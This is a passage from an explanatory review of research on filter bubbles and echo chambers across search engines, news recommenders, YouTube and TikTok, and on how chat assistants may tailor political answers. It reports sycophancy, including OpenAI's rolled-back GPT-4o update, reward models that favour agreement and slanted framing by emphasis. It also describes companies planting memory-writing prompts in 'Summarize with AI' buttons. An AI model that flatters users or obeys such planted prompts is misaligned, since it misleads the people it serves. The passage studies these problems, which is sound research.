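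Because the accounts were artificial, a reader's taste can't explain differences in what Google offered, so the design isolates the system's effect. But a scripted history may give Google much less information than years of a real person's searches. This limitation doesn't affect the finding about over-represented outlets, which concerns the selection every account got.

### Recommenders on a news site

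Newspaper websites can also recommend articles, a job editors would otherwise do. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) simulated recommendations for 500 users of a major Dutch broadsheet from a stock of 21,973 articles. The methods they tested included recommending the most popular articles, articles similar to those the user had read, and articles read by people with similar tastes (collaborative filtering). They compared the results with the choices of the paper's editors and with a random selection.

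Their measure of diversity took account of how far apart topics are, so an article on international relations and one on national politics counted as more alike than either is to an article on biology. By this measure, all the methods produced recommendations about as diverse as the editors' own, and using a reader's history could substantially increase the range of topics. If someone who read about football and health last week is now reading about the budget, a system that uses their history can suggest all three subjects, instead of only more articles about the budget.

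The editors and the recommenders chose from the same articles, so the simulation isolates the algorithm's effect. Möller and colleagues state that they did not study diversity of viewpoint, and a single newspaper's articles would hardly have allowed it. The simulation is also little guide to what would happen after months of readers responding to the recommendations and the system learning from their responses.

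### Why the results conflict

The wider literature appears to support the echo chamber hypothesis more often than these findings would suggest. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support.

Of the 129 studies, 85 used what the review calls computational social science. Researchers typically collect posts or interactions from a platform and draw a network in which, for example, a line joins two users if one has retweeted the other. They then use an algorithm to find clusters with many lines inside them and few between them. If the users in a cluster have similar politics and the separation passes some threshold, the researchers report an echo chamber.

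These studies tend to find echo chambers partly because people mostly retweet posts they agree with. A retweet network will therefore show political clusters even if everyone in it reads both sides. Which interaction researchers measure can change the result. One team studying the Chinese platform Weibo found that reposting promoted polarisation while commenting fostered consensus. Many of the studies also used data from around elections or other divisive events, and on topics such as vaccines, where clusters are most likely.

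Studies of what people are exposed to, particularly across all the media they use, tend not to find echo chambers. Of the 20 surveys in the review, 17 asked about social media in general or about the whole media diet, including television and newspapers, which a retweet network will never show. Surveys have their own weakness, because people may misremember what they read or describe their habits as more open-minded than they are. An earlier review of 55 studies, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, found the same division, with echo chambers clear in records of online behaviour and absent from people's own reports. (On the review's ten experiments it is inconsistent, stating in one place that most found echo chambers and in another that experiments tend to be inconclusive.)

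Whether a study finds an echo chamber can depend heavily on how the term is defined, as with the 2015 Facebook study. Liberals' friends posted about half as much cross-cutting news as random users would have, which a network researcher could reasonably call an echo chamber. A researcher studying exposure could note that nearly a quarter of the news their friends posted still came from the other side, and that ranking removed little of it. Hartmann and colleagues count the study among those that found no evidence for echo chambers.

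Researchers also differ in what they compare these systems with. Flaxman and colleagues compare search with going directly to a newspaper's site, Bakshy and colleagues compare the feed with everything a user's friends posted, and Möller and colleagues compare an algorithm with an editor. The choice of comparison can change the result, because social media might show a reader a wider range of news than a favourite newspaper would but a narrower range than the reader's friends had posted.

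Averages also cause confusion, because a small group can be in an echo chamber even when the typical user isn't. In both years of the Google audit, about 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to unreliable news sites. A network study of conspiracy pages concentrates on people like these, but they barely affect the results of a survey of the general public.

The count of 76 to 26 is therefore a poor guide to how common echo chambers are, and a worse one to filter bubbles, which Hartmann and colleagues also count as echo chambers. They left "selective exposure", "content exposure" and "recommendation algorithms" out of their search terms because including them produced more than 10,000 results. They also required studies to deal with social media, which excludes most work on search engines. As a result, their corpus lacks many of the studies that separate a system's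 choices from a user's. They also warn that studies with null results may be harder to publish.

Most of the research covers the United States, and Twitter and Facebook, which for years gave researchers the easiest access to data. Viewpoints are simpler to measure in a two-party country, because researchers can place every article on a single left-right scale and the opposing side is obvious. In a country with eight parties in parliament, a reader could never see the arguments of six of them and still score well for balance between left and right. The German and Dutch studies measured sources and topics instead of viewpoints, so almost all the detailed evidence on political viewpoints comes from studies of Americans.

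### How much narrowing the evidence supports

People's political reading is often narrow. In the 2013 browsing logs, readers outside the political centre read almost nothing from the other side. On both Facebook and Google, the content people chose was more partisan than what the platform showed them.

Personalised ranking narrows what people see only slightly on average. Its measured effect on Facebook was 5 to 8 per cent in 2014. In 2020 it was close to zero overall when measured by individual pages, with increases in some parts of the feed and decreases in others. Google's results differed only slightly between strong partisans. None of these studies found a system that sealed its typical user off from opposing views, and the Reuters Institute's literature review, which the Royal Society also published, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Still, the Facebook results show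 a small effect rather than none, and good evidence shows that ranking changes feeds in other ways, such as by favouring one side's politicians or more hostile posts.

The sceptics' precedent is thus sound for the average American user of Facebook and Google up to about 2020, but it is weaker for today's feeds. In 2014 Facebook's ranking mostly chose among posts from a user's friends and the pages they followed, and those friends included people from the other party. As González-Bailón and Lazer point out, Facebook has since added posts that an algorithm picks without regard to whom the user follows, and X's ranked feed also includes accounts the user doesn't follow. The ranking can now choose from far more material, and a user's friends limit that choice less.

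## Do video recommenders narrow what people see?

Friends and followed accounts barely limit what YouTube and TikTok can recommend. YouTube suggests videos on its homepage and in a sidebar beside the current video, and if the viewer does nothing, it plays the top sidebar video, labelled "up next". According to a YouTube executive, recommendations account for about 70 per cent of the videos people watch. TikTok's For You feed leaves viewers even less to decide, because it plays one video after another.

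Besides filter bubbles, critics of video recommenders fear the "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. The rabbit hole got more public attention, especially after the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested in 2018 that YouTube might be among the century's most powerful tools of radicalisation. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded from earlier research that the recommender could lead people to extreme material.

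In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of videos that come close to breaking its rules, and later reported that viewing of these videos from recommendations had fallen by half. The studies below describe YouTube after that change. Outsiders can't rebuild the older system, so these studies can't show whether the early fears were wrong or YouTube fixed the problem.

### Automated viewers that follow recommendations

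In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues tested YouTube's recommendations using 100,000 automated accounts. They looked at who had tweeted about each video and scored it from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right) based on which well-known partisans those people followed. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and had it play the up-next video 20 times in a row.

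| Homepage recommendations | Very-left personas | Very-right personas |
|---|---|---|
| First video: from the persona's own side | 77% | 82% |
| First video: from the other side | 16% | 8% |
| First eight videos: from the persona's own side | 57% | 69% |
| First eight videos: from the other side | 23% | 14% |

YouTube clearly tailored the homepage to viewing history, since the personas differed only in what they had watched. But it still recommended videos from the opposing side, and the recommendations were less one-sided than the videos each persona had just watched.

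The up-next videos showed little evidence of a rabbit hole. Over the 20 steps, the average score of videos that agreed with the persona's views moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left personas and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. However, very-right personas got 37 per cent more very-right videos at the end than at the start, while very-left personas saw no such increase in very-left videos.

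Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. These rose from 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of personas met at least one. (The list is broad. It includes channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as QAnon and white identitarian ones.)

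The recommendations also leaned right. For personas trained on centrist videos, the top homepage recommendation was right or very right 44 per cent of the time and centrist 30 per cent. A smaller group of personas watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, and their recommendations leaned heavily right too.

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, tested recommendations with 360 bots and found a left lean. Only 3 per cent of the videos YouTube recommended to new accounts were about news and politics, but 42 per cent of those were left-leaning and 6 per cent right-leaning, with most of the rest in the centre. Once a bot had watched videos with one political leaning, most of its political recommendations had the same leaning. YouTube also drew bots away from both extremes, more strongly from the far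 right than from the far left.

Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos by their audience on Twitter, while Ibrahim and colleagues used political categories from earlier studies of YouTube channels. The teams also trained their bots on different videos, so it's hard to tell which way YouTube leaned, if at all. The finding that YouTube responds to a viewer's history is more reliable, because both teams reached it despite these differences.

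### Real viewers on YouTube

Automated viewers have short, artificial histories, and they don't choose as people do. In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1,639 Americans logged in to their own accounts in autumn 2020. The researchers assigned each person one of 24 starting videos and recorded the recommendations with a browser plug-in. Some participants then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one.

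When people chose freely, YouTube showed Republicans somewhat more conservative videos than it showed everyone else. When they followed a fixed rule for choosing videos, the difference disappeared, even though their accounts still had their histories. The video currently playing mattered much more, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly.

The recommendations also drew people of every political leaning towards moderately conservative videos, and the range of views recommended narrowed the longer people followed them. This resembles the shared slant more than a filter bubble, because each person's range shrinks but in the same direction whatever their politics.

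These results seem to conflict with the strongly tailored homepages that Haroon and colleagues found. But Brown and colleagues started everyone from an assigned video and looked at what YouTube recommended next. On the homepage, no video is playing, so YouTube has to rely more on the viewer's history. Both teams could be right about the part of the site they tested. (Brown and colleagues also used a convenience sample and a single session, so slower effects could have escaped them.)

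Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked people's ordinary viewing over a longer period. A browser extension recorded what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended to them between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days. The researchers focused on "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and extremist channels, such as that of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

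Most participants never watched a video from an alternative or extremist channel. About 15 per cent saw at least one from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent saw at least one from an extremist channel. The heaviest 0.6 per cent of viewers, the equivalent of about seven people in this sample, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels.

Viewers of alternative and extremist videos on YouTube had mostly sought them out. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative videos and 85 per cent of views of extremist ones. About half of all views of both kinds came from links outside YouTube. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey also spent more time on these channels in 2020.

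Chen and colleagues then looked for rabbit holes, which they defined strictly. A person had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, on a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, and not already subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 per cent of participants, and such visits made up 0.01 per cent of all video visits.

When people watched an alternative video on YouTube, 48 per cent of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative videos. Some people may also have subscribed to a channel because of a recommendation years earlier, which the browser extension could not have recorded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may have become radicalised before 2019, and they treat their count of rabbit holes as a minimum.

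This is good evidence that YouTube rarely introduced people to extremist channels in late 2020. It is much weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because a viewer could see only mainstream liberal videos for six months without being counted in any of these figures.

### Counterfactual bots

Viewing records show what people watched but not what they would have watched by following recommendations alone. Personas show where the recommendations lead but not what a real person with the same history would have chosen. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two:

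1. The researchers take a run of 120 videos from a real person's viewing history.
2. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60 in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the 60 videos that the person actually watched next.
4. The other three stop copying the person. One always plays the up-next video, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
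5. The researchers subtract the average partisanship of each of these bots' last 60 videos from that of the control's.

The remainder is their estimate of the person's own contribution:

preference = partisanship of the control − partisanship of the bot that follows recommendations

Suppose zero is the political centre and higher scores are further right. If the person's next 60 videos average 0.15 and those of the up-next bot average 0.05, the difference of 0.10 counts as the person's preference. A negative difference would mean the recommender's videos were more partisan than the person's.

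The market research company Nielsen recorded the histories from a panel of desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. Histories dominated by far-right videos made up only about 1 per cent of the total, so the researchers over-sampled them. They tested 125 histories, 32 from centrists and 93 from the far-right group, and repeated each test two or three times on average.

Relying on recommendations led to less partisan viewing under all three rules. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the people who watched the most far-right material. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them would add 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation (0.08). The difference didn't grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos, which is further evidence against a rabbit hole. A supplementary test with far-left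 viewers gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long a viewer's political history continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the homepage further but made no difference to the sidebar.

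The method covers only YouTube after 2019, and it has other limits. Real viewers follow some recommendations and ignore others. The control's videos came from a person who was probably clicking on some recommendations too, so the "preference" is what that person's choices added to the recommender's influence. The method can't show what the same person would have watched without a recommender. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from phones.

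Scoring is another weak point. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video on a channel the same score, which is open to Messing's objection to scoring whole websites. Haroon and colleagues scored each video separately, but their method depends on who tweeted about the video, and some of those people may have been mocking it.

Still, this is the most direct attempt to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices on YouTube, and researchers could in principle adapt its approach to chat assistants.

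### Narrower than what?

Haroon and colleagues found that most videos YouTube recommends to partisans match their views, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that its recommendations moderate what partisans watch. Both findings can be true because the two teams made different comparisons.

In a hypothetical case, a woman's political viewing is 90 per cent right-wing and her YouTube homepage is 70 per cent right-wing, while a new account's homepage would be 30 per cent right-wing. YouTube has narrowed what she sees a great deal compared with the new account, but widened it compared with her own choices.

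The comparison with the new account is the relevant one for filter bubbles. By that standard, YouTube's homepage probably narrows what committed partisans see, and by more than the small effects on Facebook and Google would suggest, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison. This weakens the precedent that sceptics rely on. Their case is stronger on rabbit holes, because the evidence since 2019 gives little reason to think YouTube typically leads people to more extreme videos than they would choose themselves.

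None of these studies measured whether the videos changed viewers' opinions, but the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did measure this.

### TikTok and other short videos

TikTok's feed doesn't give users a list of suggestions to choose from. They influence it only indirectly, for example by liking or skipping videos, so their choices should explain less of what they see.

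For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts a week from the end of April 2024 until the November election. They gave each phone a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first played up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, while a neutral group played none. Each account then spent six days playing whatever the For You feed showed. Lost connections and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, so the researchers kept 323 of 567.

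TikTok tailored its recommendations. Democratic and Republican accounts both got more content favouring their own side than neutral accounts did, and both feeds became more partisan as the election approached. A lean shared by all users would have moved every account towards the same party.

TikTok gave Democratic accounts a more mixed feed than Republican accounts, mostly because it showed them more criticism of their own party. Republican accounts got about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts got from theirs, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 per cent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 per cent of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent.

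The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) examines whether popularity could explain the skew. It uses 48 models of a feed based only on measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced as large a Republican lean as TikTok's, and most of these measures predicted a Democratic lean instead.

The training videos could still have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have been responding to the type of channel as well as its politics. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't determine the cause. They also relied on transcripts to classify videos, and these were available for only 23 per cent of the distinct videos TikTok recommended.

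These accounts watched everything TikTok played, including videos that a committed partisan would skip. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used more selective accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. A language model judged whether each video suited the account's assigned interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that did, and skipped the rest after a second or two. In September 2025, accounts with one political stance got mostly videos that shared it, with occasional videos from the other side. The feeds did not become steadily more one-sided over the 15 days.

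In January 2026 the same team ran four accounts that liked political videos from both sides equally. Videos opposing right-wing politics dominated these feeds, which should have stayed roughly balanced if TikTok only reflected its users' interests. On a scale from −1 (all the political videos are of this kind) to 1 (none are), the feeds started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may partly explain this.

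This lean is the opposite of the one in 2024. In both periods, TikTok showed more videos against the party that held the presidency. That might explain the reversal, but neither audit tested it. Four accounts are also too few to establish a general lean.

On TikTok, accounts interested in American politics saw 5,117 political videos between them. Accounts interested in vaccines saw only 126 videos on that subject, and accounts interested in climate change saw six. These accounts also watched cooking videos whenever they came up, and cooking took over their feeds. Both sides of the climate debate vanished, so the feeds narrowed by topic rather than favoring one viewpoint. Pecher and colleagues describe a similar result from an audit of YouTube Shorts, in which recommendations quickly moved from the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election to entertainment.

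People also meet opposing views in the comments under a video. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found a similar overall mix of comments for accounts with different politics. On some videos, though, TikTok may have moved comments that agreed with the user nearer to the top, where people are most likely to read them.

Both audits of the For You feed used new accounts, which the researchers tracked for about two weeks at most. Somebody who has used TikTok for three years has given it far more information. That could make the political tailoring stronger, but if they mostly watch cooking and football, it could also leave less politics in the feed to tailor.

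## How a chat assistant comes to tailor its answer

Suppose two people ask the same assistant how tariffs have affected the country. Ruth imports bicycles and regards tariffs as a tax on her customers. Dale works in a steel mill and thinks tariffs saved his job. They could get different answers even if neither asks for a tailored one, because the question is only part of the text the model works from. The rest includes standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), anything the product has stored about the user, the conversation so far and any web pages the assistant has fetched. Ruth's and Dale's views can enter through all of these except the system prompt. How far the model adjusts to those views depends largely on its training.

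### The question and the conversation so far

Ruth might type "Why are we taxing our own shoppers to protect a few mills?", which shows her view without stating it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat such wording as an implied stance. Their example is a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used questions on 100 topics, each written in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The company's models stayed close to neutral when the wording was neutral or mildly slanted. Charged wording led to moderate bias, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. OpenAI's standard is that a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same.

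That standard is hard to apply when the versions are different questions. One of OpenAI's mildly conservative questions is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?", and a good answer will list costs. If Ruth asks what tariffs did to bicycle prices and Dale asks what they did to steel jobs, their answers should also differ. Differences that come from the questions themselves are closer to selective exposure than to tailoring.

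Earlier messages can also reveal a user's politics to the model, even when the final question is neutral. If Ruth complained about a customs bill ten minutes before asking about tariffs, the model reads that complaint along with her question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effect of such context with 38 students at American colleges, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. They distinguish overly agreeable answers from "perspective sycophancy", in which a model frames information from the user's point of view without necessarily endorsing it. Perspective sycophancy increased only when the model could infer the user's politics accurately. Two weeks of questions about spreadsheets might therefore not change the answer Dale gets about tariffs.

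### Custom instructions and memory

Custom instructions are standing guidance that users write to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes them from memory, which builds up from conversations and other sources.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used custom instructions and memory to test whether a user's views on one subject affect ChatGPT's answers on others. They gave ChatGPT four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The persona with Republican opinions got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the one with Democratic opinions got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. On this evidence, what Dale once said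 about gun control could affect the answers he gets about tariffs, though the study used few questions and only three accounts.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu could type the opinions into the custom instructions, but getting them into memory was harder. When they repeated the statements up to ten times, ChatGPT stored nothing. When they argued for the opinions instead, it stored support for abortion rights after eight messages, then support for diversity programmes and gun control after a single sentence each. It stored nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights. They were using GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since introduced a version of memory that continually updates a broad summary instead of adding to a list. But the experiment suggests that users can't easily predict which of their views an assistant will keep. In the study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories that CJR describes, 28 per cent contained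 information that European privacy law classes as sensitive, a category that includes political opinions.

The three products below differ in what information they use and in how a user can stop them from using it. The details come from OpenAI's page, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and a Google help page on Personal Intelligence, a Gemini feature for paying adult users in the United States.

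| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini with Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Topics it saves during chats and during tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work | Past chats, the user's instructions, and connected Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data |
| Switching it off | Memory settings; past chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again | Memory settings; "pause" keeps existing memories and "reset" deletes them | Disconnect individual apps in settings |
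| A single conversation | Temporary chat, with "Unpersonalized" selected before it starts | Incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory | Turn the feature off for that chat, or select "Try without personalization" to redo an answer |

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, but according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it does not store their politics unless they opt in. If they do, a notice appears each time Claude saves something on a sensitive topic. Even if they don't, Claude may be able to infer their political views from their work, which it does remember. For example, it may be able to infer Dale's view of tariffs from his job in a steel mill. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

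Personal Intelligence can bring data from recommenders into an assistant. If Dale connects his YouTube history, Gemini can use it, and that history reflects both what he likes and what YouTube recommended to him. Google's examples concern things like travel plans, so they don't show that the history affects political answers. Jain and colleagues mention that Meta's assistant also uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram.

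Other parties can also write to an assistant's memory. CJR reports that Microsoft researchers found 31 companies trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons containing prompts for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. If a lobby group did the same, the assistant could slant Ruth's answer towards views she doesn't hold.

### Sources from the web

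When an assistant searches the web, a user's views can affect the answer before the model starts writing it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use memory to word a search query, and gives location and diet in a restaurant search as examples. Similarly, a general question about tariffs could become a search about steel towns for Dale and one about consumer prices for Ruth. Robertson and colleagues found that much of the small partisan gap in Google's results came from what people typed. With an assistant, the software writes some of the search terms, and the user may never look at them.

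When an assistant searches the web, it works much like a recommender, so the research on search engines applies most directly at this stage. The assistant then summarizes what it found, and little of that research applies to this step. OpenAI left web search out of its test of political bias because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

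Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick.
3. Training moves the assistant towards high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it departs from the original model.

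Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the third step, training reweights every possible answer according to its score *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes. To see what the formula implies, suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user 73 per cent of the time. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, this gives the agreeing answer a score about 1 higher, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Suppose also that the original model agreed with Dale in 20 per cent of its answers, which is odds of 0.25. With β = 1, training multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7, and the model now agrees with him 40 per cent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. (This assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score,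 and likewise all correcting ones.)

If only 1 per cent of the original model's answers had agreed with him, β = 1 would raise that share to less than 3 per cent. So the effect is small where a model already gives almost always the same answer. It can be larger on questions where the answers vary, and whether tariffs were worth their cost is probably one of these.

The raters in this example favour answers that agree with whoever is asking, whether or not they favour tariffs themselves, so the same training moves Dale's answers towards supporting tariffs and Ruth's towards opposing them. Collecting equal numbers of ratings on questions from both camps would not cancel this bias. Approval training could therefore produce the split pattern, in which each side gets its own slant, whereas raters who all disliked tariffs would give everyone the same slant.

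Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When there were more answers to choose from, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Approval training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. However, these questions all had correct answers, and a rater comparing two accounts of whether tariffs were good for the country has less to weigh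 against the appeal of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters reward agreement. An agreeing answer may feel kinder, or the rater may hold the same belief as the user. They conjecture that if the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when Dale gives a thumbs-up to the answer to his own question.

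### The GPT-4o update and the rules on neutrality

OpenAI began using such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

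The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. The new model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since added one, and said that behaviour problems would be grounds for blocking a release.

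The episode shows that a company can reverse an over-agreeable model within days, and that its usual measures can miss the problem. Users could see the flattery, but a model that gave Ruth and Dale slightly different accounts of tariffs would probably have drawn fewer complaints.

Developers also set written rules for political answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including defaults that users can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may pick up tone and style from context, but should depart from objectivity only on explicit instructions. Dale can therefore ask for the best case for tariffs and get it, but ChatGPT shouldn't give him that case just because it infers he would like it. A custom instruction that reads "I support tariffs" falls in between, since it is explicit but doesn't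 request anything. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet. The *Model Spec* also covers only the model, not product features such as memory and custom instructions.

Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rewards it for answers that do so. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company's own test rated Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent even-handed, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The scores reflect how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. They don't measure whether it would treat Ruth and Dale differently after building up six months of memory about them.

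US government rules against partisan AI could also encourage tailoring. An American executive order of July 2025 sought to keep "woke" AI out of government use, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Federal guidance now tells developers not to build partisan judgements into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* warns that companies could meet this demand by quietly guessing what each user wants, and recommends a visible menu of viewpoints instead. It also cites research that complicates the commercial case for agreeing with users. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best.

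As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires software that can recognise agreement, which they acknowledge is difficult because an answer can agree through selective framing alone.

### What changes when the system writes the answer

A recommender can show Dale only what somebody has already made. If he supports tariffs but dislikes the president who imposed them, few articles will suit him exactly, so his feed will have to include some that irritate him. Because an assistant can write something new to suit him, its tailoring should narrow what he reads more than a recommender's does. An assistant can also put the free-trade case in terms that a steelworker would take seriously, if its training and instructions favour that.

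Feeds and results pages also display several items at once, and even Haroon and colleagues' most partisan automated viewers got some videos from the other side. Someone who clicks on none of these still learns that they exist. If an assistant omits the case against tariffs, Dale won't see it anywhere else on his screen, so a one-sided answer narrows what he sees more than a one-sided ranking does and is harder to notice. But if the answer includes the other side, he is more likely to read it there than behind a link he could skip. The model's default behavior therefore matters more when the user sees a single answer instead of a list.

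A feed uses a person's clicks to choose what to recommend next. An assistant without memory has no such loop, because each conversation starts afresh. A user's thumbs-up may be used in later training, but it is pooled with everyone else's, so it trains the model to agree with users in general rather than with that user. The range of views a user sees should therefore narrow less over time than it could on a feed. Memory removes some of this protection. Words also reveal more about a user's views than clicks do. Someone who opens an article about steel tariffs may support or oppose them, but someone who writes "tariffs saved my job" almost certainly supports them, so an assistant could adjust after one message.

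An assistant usually responds only when a user asks something. Someone scrolling through a feed for pictures of her niece may come across a post defending tariffs, but she is unlikely to get such a defence from an assistant while asking about bicycle gears. This makes narrowing stronger for people who replace a feed with an assistant, but matters less for those who replace a search engine, which also responds to queries.

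Users can ask an assistant follow-up questions, which should weaken narrowing. Dale can ask what an economist who opposes tariffs would say, and get a reply in seconds without looking for an article or knowing whom to search for. The benefit depends on whether he asks and what he asks. An annoyed challenge may instead lead the assistant to drop the opposing view. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user merely suggested a wrong one.

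The main problem with slant by emphasis is that it is hard to see. Suppose both answers report that importers paid more, that some steelmakers gained and that the government collected revenue. Ruth's opens with the importers and gives the steelmakers half a sentence, and Dale's does the opposite. As with the impeachments in Lazovich's outputs, no statement is false. Both answers also cite the same sources, so scoring them by source, as the Facebook and Google studies did with news sites, would show no difference. Models can write this way. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, researchers instructed GPT-4o to give historical summaries a liberal or conservative slant, and it did so through framing, tone and emphasis while keeping the facts accurate.

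An assistant's answers also vary at random, so Ruth may get a different one if she asks again. That could widen her view a little, but mainly it makes tailoring harder to detect. Suppose the model opens with higher prices in 70 per cent of its answers to Ruth and 40 per cent of its answers to Dale. If they compare one answer each, they will find no difference in the opening 46 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of the time only Dale's answer will open with higher prices, the reverse of the overall pattern. Gemini's button for redoing an answer without personalisation has the same weakness, since the second answer might have differed anyway. For this reason, *AI Pandering* repeated each combination of persona and tone 100 times.

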